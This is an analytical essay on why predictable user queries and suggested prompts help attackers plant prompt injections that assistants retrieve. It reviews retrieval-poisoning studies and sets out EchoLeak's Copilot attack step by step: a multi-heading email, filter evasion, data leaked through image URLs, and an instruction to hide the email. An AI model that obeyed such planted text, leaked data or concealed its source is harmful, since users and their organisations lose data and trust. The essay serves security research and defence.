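# Predictable user queries and suggested prompts as a security weakness in AI assistants

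## How a forecast of what users ask helps an attacker

Many people make much the same requests of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether by typing, speaking or clicking. For example, they ask for a summary of a page, a list of the day's emails or a draft reply. This predictability helps attackers because several kinds of attack work only if the attacker correctly guesses what the user will ask, how the user will reply, or what the assistant will do next.

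Some of the regularity comes from the products. A suggested prompt is a ready-made request that an assistant or a website offers for the user to click. A pre-filled prompt is contained in a link. When the user clicks the link, the prompt appears in the assistant's input box or runs at once. An agent is an assistant that acts as well as answers. It calls tools (such as a mailbox, a browser or a program that runs code), reads the results and picks its next step. Many agents come with a default workflow, a sequence of steps that is the same in every installation unless someone changes it.

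### How planted text reaches an assistant

A language model's training data ends at some date and leaves out private files. To answer questions about this week's email or a company's travel policy, the assistant first looks up relevant documents, which is called retrieval. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A separate program, the embedding model, turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system stores an embedding for every document and picks the few that are closest to the request's. It will therefore find a page on reimbursement for a question about claiming train fares, even if the two share almost no words. The language model then reads the chosen documents along with the request, and answers or acts.

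Language models receive the user's request and any documents as one body of text, and they cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can type hostile instructions as the assistant's user (direct prompt injection) or target other users by hiding instructions in content their assistants will read, such as an email or a web page (indirect prompt injection). Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that indirect injection scales without further effort, since one poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

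### Where the attacker has to guess

Planted text has no effect unless the system retrieves it. Chang and colleagues put malicious text into eleven standard document collections and ran ordinary requests against them. The text alone was never retrieved, because legitimate documents were always closer to the request. The researchers then added a string of about ten word fragments to the front of the text, which moved the embedding of the whole closer to that of one particular request. A program finds such a string by generating thousands of candidates, keeping the closest, generating more like those, and repeating. It doesn't need access to the embedding model's inner workings, only the ability to submit text and get embeddings back, a service that OpenAI and others sell. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per target request, and on most of the collections the text then appeared among the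 top five results nearly every time. The attacker must choose the target request before running the program.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured how much an attacker gains from predicting users' queries more accurately. They planted passages in a collection of 8.8 million and tested nine embedding models. Their attacker had full access to each model, so the results are near the worst case.

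| What the attacker knows about the request | Passages planted | How often a planted passage reaches the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 1 | Always, and in first place |
| Topic only | 10 | For more than half of requests, on six of the nine models |
| Almost nothing | 1 | Never |
| Almost nothing | 100 | For roughly 5–20% of requests, on most models |

Knowing the topic of a query gives an attacker most of what they need, and the exact wording mainly reduces the number of passages they have to plant. This matters because agents often rewrite a request before they search. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the rewritten requests sometimes differed greatly from the originals, but the searches still returned the planted emails almost every time.

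A hidden instruction may also wait for a particular reply from the user. Some agents fix their plan before they read untrusted content, so an instruction in an email cannot immediately trigger a new action. Brodt and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the planted text leads the agent to carry a conditional instruction into the conversation, such as to do something once the user says thanks. The agent then acts on it in a later turn. The attacker has to predict how the user will answer the assistant, and short polite replies are among the easiest things to predict.

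Finally, the injected task has to fit what the agent is already doing. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases in which the attacker can foresee which decisions a text will inform but doesn't know the exact request. In one case, the attacker is a buyer in a marketplace dispute. The buyer cannot see what the platform will ask its agent, but can count on the agent reading the buyer's evidence before it sets a refund. The buyer therefore cites a false policy in the evidence that adds a $175 repair cost, which raises the refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. Across five models, attacks of this type succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence. Restricting which tools the agent may call lowered the rate only to 15.4%, since issuing a refund was already part of the agent's task.

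*TopicAttack* (2025) reports a related result for attackers who cannot see the user's request. They infer its subject from the page they are poisoning, then use an invented conversation to lead from that subject to their own instruction. Against one small open model, defended by repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, the method succeeded in about 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the best earlier method and 20% for a bare instruction. The method also includes a reminder meant to defeat that defence, so the topic match alone cannot account for the result.

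Vague requests make it easier for an attacker to make an injected task look like part of the request. If a user asks an agent to go through their email and do whatever is needed, almost any injected task can pass for part of the job. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advises users to avoid such requests and give agents explicit instructions.

### A simple model of the odds

Call what a user wants, whatever the wording, an intent, and let pᵢ be the share of all requests that carry the i-th most common intent. An attacker who prepares for the k most common intents is ready for a share of requests called the coverage:

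C(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Researchers who study password guessing use the same sum. The few very common requests make up the head of the distribution and the many rare ones its tail, so each further guess adds no more coverage than the one before. The chance of success on a single request is then

P = C(k) × r × o

where r is the chance that the system retrieves the planted text when the guess is right, and o is the chance that the model obeys the text once it has read it. C(k) × r is the exposure, the share of requests for which a planted document is among those retrieved. (The model treats every wrong guess as a failure, which slightly understates the attacker's chances.)

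Exposure and obedience should be considered separately, because a model can retrieve planted text without obeying it. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models 104 planted pages that had all reached the top five search results. They confirmed no cases in which a model carried out the planted task, though a few cases were unclear. Chang and colleagues got near-perfect retrieval in all their email tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but obedience varied widely. A single agent ran the attacker's code about 2% of the time, while a team of agents built on the same model ran it in up to 80% of trials. Zhou and colleagues also designed a filter that acts only on exposure, which it cut from 94% to 16% with a search engine that matches words. They fixed their planted pages beforehand, so this result is little evidence of how the filter would perform against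 an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

Published success rates often leave out coverage. For their email test, Chang and colleagues had a language model write ten likely questions from one user's mailbox and planted one email for each question, which amounts to setting C(k) to 1. Zhang and colleagues state that they also pair every attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a real attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time, but every test used the same request, for research into the day's emails about a new-employee process. The same email would presumably succeed much less often against a user who asked about something unrelated.

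Suppose that 20 intents cover 10% of requests and that a user makes ten requests a week. The chance that none of the ten matches is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

for at least one match. A match is still some way from a successful attack. If the system retrieves the text nine times in ten and the model obeys half the time, the weekly chance of success is about 37%. If the model obeys only 2% of the time, it is below 2%.

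The 10% is an assumption that is hard to check. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that the ten most common types of task made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai in February, down from 24% in November. But each type is a broad category of occupational work, with too many different requests for a single planted text to match them all.

The formula also assumes that each of the ten requests is drawn independently from the whole population's habits. This overstates the attacker's chances, because people repeat themselves and matches are therefore concentrated among fewer users. If half the users make a covered request 2% of the time and the other half 18%, the average is still 10%, but the share of users with at least one match in a week falls from 65% to 52%. In the extreme case, where a tenth of users ask only covered questions and the rest never do, the share is 10%.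 The model's responses to a planted text are not independent either, because a model that does not follow the text on Monday will probably not follow it on Tuesday.

Requests about a topic also cluster at certain times. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. This makes planted text about tax less likely to match a user's request in a typical week, but more likely if the attacker plants it in March, shortly before the peak.

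So far this section has covered untargeted guessing, which predicts what people in general will do rather than what one known person will do. An attacker who knows the victim's job and current project can estimate how often that person asks each question, instead of relying on how often the population does. The same number of guesses may then cover far more of the victim's queries. The email test by Chang and colleagues comes closer to this case, because its ten questions were drawn from a single user's correspondence.

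### Requests, steps and answers

Predictable requests are easily confused with a predictable sequence of steps inside the agent or predictable answers from the model, but each can exist without the others. For example, users might phrase a scheduling request in a hundred ways while the agent always opens the calendar first.

The order of steps matters because an agent may finish before it reaches the poisoned source. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted instructions in the output of the first, second or third tool an agent was due to call, in 20 scenarios. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first tool, 20% at the second and 10% at the third. The rate fell because the model often stopped before it reached the planted text, as it did in 13 of the 20 runs at each later position,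 not because it grew more careful. Twenty runs per position is a small sample, and Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on the same scenarios, never followed the instructions, partly because it called fewer tools. Still, the result suggests why an attacker would want to know an agent's default workflow, especially what it opens first.

Predictability in the model's answers mostly affects o. Brodt and colleagues note that a language model may obey a text once and ignore it the next time, whereas in older attacks on databases a given input has the same effect every time. Developers can remove almost all of this randomness, as Rashidi did, although one of his scenarios still took a different number of steps when repeated. An attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the same assistant learns more when its answers vary less.

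A defence against one of these may not affect the others. Making a model's wording more random does not change what its users ask for, and rewording requests does not help if the agent still starts by opening the same poisoned file.

### Attackers who need no forecast

Forecasting may matter less than all this implies, because an attacker who writes the request doesn't need to guess it. With a pre-filled prompt, for example, the user only clicks. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a service that requests pass through on their way to the assistant. This attacker adds the same text to every request. The text contains a question the attacker chose, so any request, whatever its subject, becomes more likely to retrieve passages planted to match that question.

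Other attackers try to cover every request a user might make. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on a fixed set of requests known beforehand from attacks without a fixed target, and puts 31 of 64 attack papers in the second group. That count includes data theft by repeated questioning, where the attacker asks the questions. Some attackers in this group invent personas and generate requests such people might make, while others search for a single passage that the system will retrieve for requests on unrelated subjects. Money is hardly an obstacle, since a thousand guesses would cost $210 at the lowest price that Chang and colleagues report.

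The objection holds where the attacker controls the request, but it is about half right for planted text. An attacker may be able to plant a thousand web pages unnoticed, but not a thousand strange emails in one mailbox, and a good forecast reduces the number needed to a handful. Many of the attacks that Xu and colleagues class as aimed at unknown requests still start from a chosen person, topic or claim. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, even the attacker who knew "almost nothing" had a sample of 25,000 real search queries, and a hundred passages built from it still missed at least four in five requests on most models. Passages built from the same general sample did notably better against question sets confined to one field, such as finance or science. An attacker therefore starts with a fair forecast for any assistant with a narrow job, such as a travel-expenses helper, because its purpose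 is obvious.

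## How repetitive requests to assistants are, and what suggestions do to them

Much of the evidence on how often requests repeat comes from engineers who want to cut the cost of running large language models. Some services put a semantic cache, a store of past requests and their answers, in front of the model. When a new request arrives, the cache computes its embedding and finds the closest stored request. If the two are similar enough, the service returns the old answer without running the model. The share of requests answered this way is the cache's hit rate. It measures repetition because a hit means that someone has already asked for roughly the same thing.

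### What a hit rate measures

A cache's hit rate is a rough measure of repetition, because it depends on how similar two requests must be before the cache treats them as one. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tests several caches on the same 120,000 web searches. The hit rate was 23.2% with a similarity threshold of 0.97 (the maximum is 1) and 8.6% with a threshold of 0.99. The paper's own design, which limits wrong answers to 1% of queries, reached 6.9%, and vCache, an earlier design with the same aim, reached 3.5%. A low hit rate may therefore reflect a cautious cache rather than a lack of repetition.

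Even a perfect cache's hit rate can be far higher than the share of requests an attacker's guesses would cover. If people ask 500 different questions, each exactly twice, the cache answers half of the 1,000 requests, because it has already seen each question when it is asked again. Yet the ten best guesses cover only 20 requests, or 2%. A hit can match any earlier request, however rare, whereas an attacker has to name the popular ones in advance. Repetition still sets a ceiling on coverage, since every covered request after the first of its kind is also a hit.

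### Repetition in web searches

Cui and colleagues also report a measure of repetition that doesn't depend on a cache's settings. Their benchmark sorts queries into paraphrase classes, groups that ask for the same thing in different words. Two searches for credit cards for people with very bad credit, for example, share a class. Thirty percent of the searches had no paraphrase anywhere in the stream. In classes with 20 or more members, a cache could have answered 96% of queries by reusing the answer to an earlier one.

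The 30% is informative because it means that 70% of searches matched at least one other among the 120,000. The 30% would be lower in a longer stream, since a search that occurs once in 120,000 may occur many times in 100 million. The 96% adds little, because only the first query in a class is new, so any class of 20 is 95% reusable. An average of 96% implies about 25 queries per class. A guess that matches a class of 25 covers 0.02% of the stream, and 100 such guesses cover about 2%. The most popular classes may be much larger than average, but these figures don't support the assumption in the earlier worked example that 20 intents cover 10% of requests.

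The grouping is also imperfect. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes the benchmark as a subset of 150,000 queries from ORCAS, a public log of web searches. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), a small language model judged which queries were interchangeable, and a program then merged the matches into classes. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same class, even if A and C are not interchangeable. A small manual audit for the same paper found occasional inconsistencies among near-duplicates, and Cui and colleagues found that the labels grouped queries more loosely than human reviewers did. The true share of singletons is therefore probably above 30%.

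The search data is also limited because people search the web differently from how they talk to an assistant. Cui and colleagues tested prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and their cache answered 25.5% of them at the same 1% error limit. But the benchmark adds paraphrases written by a language model, so the higher rate is weak evidence of how often people repeat one another. In the search data, queries of eight or more words were 76% reusable, against 57% for five-word queries, which suggests that longer requests to an assistant may not be harder to anticipate.

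### Coding questions and conversation

Coding is often said to be the repetitive part of assistants' work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* that the most common 10% of coding and documentation queries account for 45% of that traffic. They report that caches answer 40–60% of such queries, but only 5–15% of queries in conversation and specialised subjects such as law.

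Probably no one measured these numbers. Wang and colleagues present them as typical of a production system that handles 100,000 queries an hour, but they name no service, dataset or method of counting. They also say that coding queries follow a power law, in which frequency falls steeply from the most common item to the rest. They cite a 1999 paper on web caching and a 2006 paper on generating test queries for databases, neither of which could have examined questions to a language model. The numbers are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues give the power law an exponent of about 1.2, so the frequency of the item at rank r is proportional to 1/r^1.2. With 1,000 distinct queries, the top tenth would then account for about 83% of traffic rather than 45%, and with more distinct queries the share would be higher.

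The general idea is plausible, since coding requests draw on a limited vocabulary of keywords and function names. But this also makes their hit rates harder to interpret, because embeddings of coding requests lie close together. A cache can match a request to sort a list in ascending order with one to sort it in descending order, and count the mistake as a hit. This closeness might also help an attacker, because a passage placed near one coding request would be near many others. That would fit Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that planted passages did better against question sets confined to one field.

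### Where the figure of 31% comes from

Papers on caching often say that about a third of requests to chatbots are repeats. The figure comes from *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students. Each participant ran a script on their own computer that compared every request with their earlier ones, and shared only three totals with the researchers. On average, 31% of a participant's requests were very similar to at least one they had made before.

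The script never compared one person's requests with another's, so the 31% figure is almost no evidence of how well an attacker could predict a stranger's requests. The paper's abstract and two later papers leave out this limit. The abstract says only that repeated queries make up about 31% of the total. Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, compared the finding with older studies in which about 33% of web searches were repeats, and called it a similar phenomenon. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, then merged the two findings and wrote that about 33% of web searches and chatbot logs are repeated or similar.

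The original figure is more relevant to targeted guessing. The 20 participants had made over 27,000 requests in an average of 332 days, or about four a day each, and more than a quarter of the requests resembled something the same person had asked before. An attacker who has seen someone's history could therefore predict some later requests reasonably well. But the count presumably includes cases where a person got a poor answer and immediately reworded the question, which are of little use to an attacker. The script also left out long requests, which may repeat less often.

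### Broad categories and specific requests

Anthropic's types of task are too broad to reveal specific requests, and studies of public conversations have the same problem. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 70% were open-ended, meaning they had many acceptable answers. A language model labelled 58% of the open-ended queries as creative content generation and 15.2% as brainstorming (a query could have several labels). It also identified 314 kinds of query that the researchers' initial scheme did not include. Someone who correctly guesses that a user wants creative writing still doesn't know whether they want a wedding vow or a product description.

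The conversation so far only partly helps predict the next question. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, studied 250 exchanges with an assistant for Adobe's marketing software. The user's next question was unrelated to the session in 36% of cases, expanded on the topic in 30%, and followed up on the assistant's answer in only 11%. This assistant had a narrow purpose, so people using a general one may well change the subject even more often.

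### What suggested prompts might change

Suggested prompts can make more requests identical even if the requests people type stay as varied as before. If clicks on the same four suggestions made up 5% of all requests, an attacker could cover at least 5% of requests with four guesses and would know the exact wording. The effect depends on how often people click suggestions and how many different ones the product shows.

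Companies have tested suggestions on live users, but mostly to see whether they increase activity. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, describe a trial at ByteDance, on an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. About 20% of the people who opened the assistant left without starting a conversation. The researchers built a system that summarises a user's past sessions, picks out interests that the user seems likely to return to, and writes a short list of starters about them. In a test that ran for more than a month, the personalised starters raised the click rate by 9.4% compared with the starters already in use. (The abstract gives 94.25%, but the main text and results table give 94.25 per thousand.)

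Zheng and colleagues report the increase in click rate only in relative terms, so the share of requests that came from clicks is unknown. The share of users who started any conversation rose by only 0.13%. Either few people click on starters, or most of the extra clicks came from people who would have asked something anyway. The second case matters more for predictability, because suggestions would be replacing requests that users would otherwise have written themselves.

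In the same study, when the researchers trained the system only on which starters users engaged with, the average number of topics among its starters fell from 5.59 to 2.37. Adding a reward for variety brought it back to 5.28. In the live test, the click rate rose by 9.4% with the more varied version and 5.6% with the narrow one. A company that wants clicks therefore has some reason to avoid showing everyone the same few prompts. But the pressure towards uniformity remained, as versions trained on more recent user data covered fewer topics than earlier ones.

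Personalisation makes untargeted guessing harder, because users no longer all see the same suggestions, but it may help an attacker who targets one person. In one example, a user had discussed anime and costume-making, and the system suggested asking which *One Piece* character is easiest for a beginner to dress up as. Someone who knew about these hobbies could plausibly guess the topic, though not the exact sentence, and the topic is most of what an attacker needs for retrieval.

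Suggestions made mid-conversation face similar pressures. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant at Alibaba to offer clickable follow-up questions. The training penalised questions the assistant could not handle, which narrows the range of suggestions, but also rewarded added detail, such as a brand or a budget, which widens it. Compared with an earlier version of the system, the new suggestions raised chat activity by 6.81% and orders by 8.47%, so they evidently affected purchases as well as clicks.

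In Adobe's study, ten people familiar with the software compared two sets of suggestions, partly on how likely they would be to choose one as their next question. They preferred the new set in 35.4% of comparisons and the old set in 27.8%. The researchers did not measure clicks, so the results show which suggestions seem useful but not how many people would follow them. More than a third of the next questions in Adobe's logs had nothing to do with the session, so suggestions based on the latest answer could match those questions only by chance.

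None of these three studies measures whether users' requests as a whole became more or less alike, which is what coverage depends on. A company could measure this by showing suggestions to a random half of its users and comparing how many distinct requests each half sends. The count would need to include typed requests, because people may read a suggestion and type something similar instead of clicking it.

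### How alike the models' outputs are

Language models now write many suggestions. Adobe's assistant, for instance, generates them from the user's question, the answer and the answer's source documents. An attacker with access to the same product could ask a common question and note the suggestions. The more the model's output varies, the less likely another user is to see the same ones. Similarly, when a coding model invents the name of a software package, an attacker can prepare for that name only if the model produces it repeatedly.

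Jiang and colleagues argue that language models' responses to open-ended queries vary very little, a pattern they call an "Artificial Hivemind". They collected 50 responses to each of 100 such queries from each of more than 70 models, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to a query was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

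Rewording a query does not always prevent such repetition. The researchers give examples in which paraphrases of a query produced responses with identical phrases. An attacker who rehearses with one wording may therefore learn something about the response to another, but examples alone cannot show how often this happens.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what a similarity score of 0.8 means, and the strength of the similarity results depends on this. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with responses to unrelated prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and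 comparing it to a thief. They identified these pairs both by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label each response's main idea. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8.

A score above 0.8 therefore does not show that two responses express the same idea. Part of the original finding still holds, because the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Nobody can say whether models are unusually repetitive without a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such a set, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

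How often the most common output appears matters more to an attacker than the comparison with people, and the reanalysis contains stronger evidence of predictability here than the similarity scores do. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the original responses, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new set from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river, so guessing "river" would be right at least four times in five in either set. However, time was an extreme case. On most measures, it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

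Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a larger change than a paraphrase, using prompts that explicitly asked the models to be original and avoid the obvious idea. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. This fell to 34–35% under the two most effective prompts, one of which told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. But the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to 39–45%, and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

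## EchoLeak and the value of knowing the question in advance

Repeated requests help an attacker only if planted text reaches the model when someone makes one of them. In early 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could steal an organisation's data by sending one email to an employee who used Copilot. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that they told Microsoft in January, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft says that the flaw affected no customers.

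### How the attack worked

Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send them email, and Copilot searches their mailboxes along with their files, internal websites and chats. The attacker's email contained instructions for the model, worded as if for the recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions. It took the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the address and the information in it to the attacker.

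Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. The page could load images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The email also included an instruction never to mention the email, so the employee would have seen nothing odd except perhaps a broken image.

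Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. Ravia (2025) goes further in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, stating that the attack does not rely on specific user behaviour. But the attack could not work until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. A request to summarise recent emails might have retrieved it whatever it was about, if the employee made the request soon enough. The question also limited what the attacker could steal, since the model could leak only what was in its context, mainly the chat so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. An employee who asked about parental leave would presumably have been more likely to expose personnel files than plans for a merger.

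### One email with many headings

Ravia, who heads the research team, explains that they wanted many widely spread embeddings so that Copilot would retrieve the email. An attacker can get these by sending many emails, or by sending one long one, because retrieval systems usually cut long documents into chunks and store a separate embedding for each chunk. Ravia rejects the simpler approach of studying the target and writing an email about what they are likely to ask, because it gives a "relatively poor retrieval rate". A short email has a single embedding, and only questions close to it will retrieve the email.

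The researchers first considered a method that did not require guessing what users would ask about. They would repeat the instructions many times with random misspellings, hoping that the language model would interpret every copy correctly while the embedding model placed the copies far apart. With an older OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its garbled version fell as low as 0.7, below the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not find misspellings that would spread the copies well.

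Instead, they divided the email into sections, each with a heading that introduced it as a complete guide to a common office subject, such as employee onboarding, HR questions or leave of absence. The same instructions followed every heading. Ravia reports that this made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate, no number of headings and no comparison with an email about one subject. The claim that guessing a target's questions works poorly is therefore supported by an argument about embeddings but no published test.

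### Whether the headings were a forecast

The headings are better described as a larger number of vaguer guesses about what the user will ask, though Ravia presents them as an alternative to guessing. They name subjects that come up in almost any office, and they would have been useless if employees never asked Copilot about them. An email with headings on crystal growth and medieval farming might spread just as widely across the embedding space, but it would match almost no one's questions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, also reads the method as guessing in a blog post of the same title, which describes the chunks as text that Copilot might return for "likely queries".

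The long email raises k, the number of guesses, without raising the number of emails. The attacker also doesn't need to research the victim. The same email about onboarding and leave could go to employees of a thousand companies, whereas a forecast of what one person will ask is useful for only one mailbox.

The misspelling method would have relied less on predicting the user's question, but it would probably have worked badly. The open embedding models that Chang and colleagues tested place each text in a space of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so no email could be long enough to cover it evenly. A garbled copy can also land far from the original without landing near anything a person would ask. Questions about work presumably occupy a small part of the space, and an attacker who does not know which part will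 waste most of the copies.

Some evidence suggests that generic business text alone does not get an email retrieved. Chang and colleagues discuss an earlier attack in which the malicious email began with an ordinary description of a company. In their own tests, systems almost never retrieved such an email. EchoLeak's headings at least name subjects a user might ask about.

Even naming the subject of a query may not be enough to get planted text retrieved. In their simplest attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif filled planted passages with sample queries without optimising the text. When a passage contained the exact query, it reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the embedding model. When the attacker had only other queries on the same topic, the method failed on nearly every model. The passages had to compete with 8.8 million others from the web, which is harder than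 competing with the emails in a mailbox. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that plain headings would work as well in other products as they apparently did in Copilot.

### What the exact question is worth

The strings that Chang and colleagues optimised show what an attacker gains from knowing a question word for word, though the gain depends on how the string is made and what it has to beat.

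In each round, the program draws 5,000 candidate strings, keeps the best fifth and raises the chance of drawing the fragments they contain. After 30 rounds and 150,000 calls to the embedding model, the best string tends to be a jumble of words related to the question. For a question about a science-fantasy series, it contained "Books", "Worlds" and "Fantasy" among stray punctuation.

Longer strings work better. Averaged over the eleven collections, three fragments put the planted text in the top five for 28% of target questions, five fragments for 63% and ten for 94%. The size of the collection made no visible difference, and some collections of several million documents were as easy to attack as one of 3,600. Success depended instead on how well the legitimate documents answered the question.

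To enter the top five, the planted text has to be closer to the question than the fifth-best legitimate document. The attack achieved this for 74% of questions in MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries. The fifth-best document's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed. In a medical collection where that similarity averaged about 0.64, the attack reached the top five for every question.

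This is a drawback of EchoLeak's choice of subjects, because many companies have their own guides to onboarding and leave. An attacker's email on those subjects has to compete with good answers, while an unusual question may have no good answer. The easiest questions to predict may therefore be among the hardest to get an email retrieved for, just as advertisers face more competition for popular search keywords.

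The attacker also has to guess the embedding model. Strings made with a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the target system used OpenAI's model. Strings made with OpenAI's model carried over better, averaging 74% across the models tested. An attacker using this method on Copilot would have faced the same obstacle that led Aim's researchers to write plain headings.

### When an agent rewrites the question

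In one of Chang and colleagues' email tests, the user asked how many deal discrepancies occur daily and what the most common types are, and the agent searched for "deal discrepancies report". Rewriting the question in this way rarely kept the optimised emails out of the results. An attacker who knew the question could do nearly as well without optimisation, by copying the question into the email. With GPT-4o as the agent, this put the email in the top five results every time in three of the four tasks, and 56% of the time in the fourth, where the malicious text was less similar to the question.

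Rewriting may even help an attacker who has to predict a user's question, because it can reduce the question to its subject. Two employees who phrase a question differently could end up with the same search. The experiment used only one wording for each question, so it did not test this.

The experiment also didn't test whether an attacker could predict the questions, because the attacker already had them. An outsider would struggle to guess them. The mailbox came from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and the ten questions are about things like broker fees, delivery points and errors in trading records. An email with sections on onboarding, HR and leave would not have matched any of them.

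A language model wrote these questions, so the employee might not have asked them, but the contrast with EchoLeak suggests that coverage depends heavily on what people ask about. If people mostly ask an office assistant about matters common to all offices, one untargeted email could match a good share of their questions. But to match questions about their own work, the attacker needs to know what that work is.

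### How much a few words are worth

A realistic attacker will often know more than a question's subject but not its exact wording. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much the attacker knew. They used SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts with claims to check against them. For each claim, they planted five documents that contained some of its words followed by a standard malicious text, and recorded whether at least one of the five reached the top ten results.

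The clearest results come from 162 long claims, which averaged 10.6 distinct terms after the researchers removed very short and very common words. Two terms picked at random, about a fifth of the total, gave an exposure of 39.5%. Four terms gave 89.5%, and the full claim gave 100%. An attacker who can predict four of the important words in a long question therefore gains little by predicting the rest.

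This probably overstates how useful a guess is outside the experiment. The researchers took the terms from the claim itself, so every "guess" was correct, whereas someone who guesses the subject of a question may choose different words from the user. Scientific claims also contain many rare terms, which greatly help a search engine that matches words. The system in this test combined word matching with an embedding method from around 1990. The researchers tested a modern embedding model only with the full query, for which exposure was 99–100%.

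In a second collection, NFCorpus, the number of known words can be misleading because queries averaged only 2.5 usable terms. Knowing two terms gave 85% exposure, but more than half the queries had no usable terms beyond those two. Knowing the full query gave only 91%, so even predicting a query perfectly does not guarantee retrieval.

The number of planted documents mattered less than how many of the query's words the attacker knew. An attacker who knew the full query achieved 100% exposure on SciFact and 89% on NFCorpus with a single document, almost the same as with five. Sung and colleagues did not report the same comparison for attackers who knew only two or four terms, for whom extra documents might be more useful.

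### Text that survives rewording

Text written for one wording of a question may fail when a user asks the same thing differently. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with attacks that plant false answers. When they paraphrased the questions, the success rates of four earlier attacks fell by 40–50%.

They then trained a small language model to write passages that work more reliably. During training, a passage scored higher if it was similar to the question and if a test model repeated its false answer, and higher still if both were true for several paraphrases of the question. The researchers also cut passages in two at random and scored the better half, because real systems may split a passage between chunks. EchoLeak's researchers had dealt with chunks more crudely, by repeating their instructions under every heading.

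In the main test, on questions about the Harry Potter books, a single passage of about 31 words produced the attacker's answer for 88% of questions in their original wording and 81% when paraphrased. The best earlier attack reached 54% with the original wording. The attacker could not query the target system and did not know which retriever it used, but all six retrievers in the study returned the planted passages almost every time, including one that matched words and one that combined methods.

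Training for paraphrases and split passages affected the answers more than retrieval. Without it, the retrieval rate fell from 100% to 91%, while the success rate fell from 88% to 59%. One plausible reason is that the system sometimes retrieved a fragment that matched the question but no longer contained the false answer.

The attacker still has to choose a question before the model can write a passage for it. The trained model can handle questions that were not in its training data, though its success fell from 83% to 74% on a set of news questions. An attacker using Confundo therefore has little need to predict a user's wording, but must still predict what the user wants to know. Because it depends so little on wording, Confundo is also a problem for defences that reword requests before searching.

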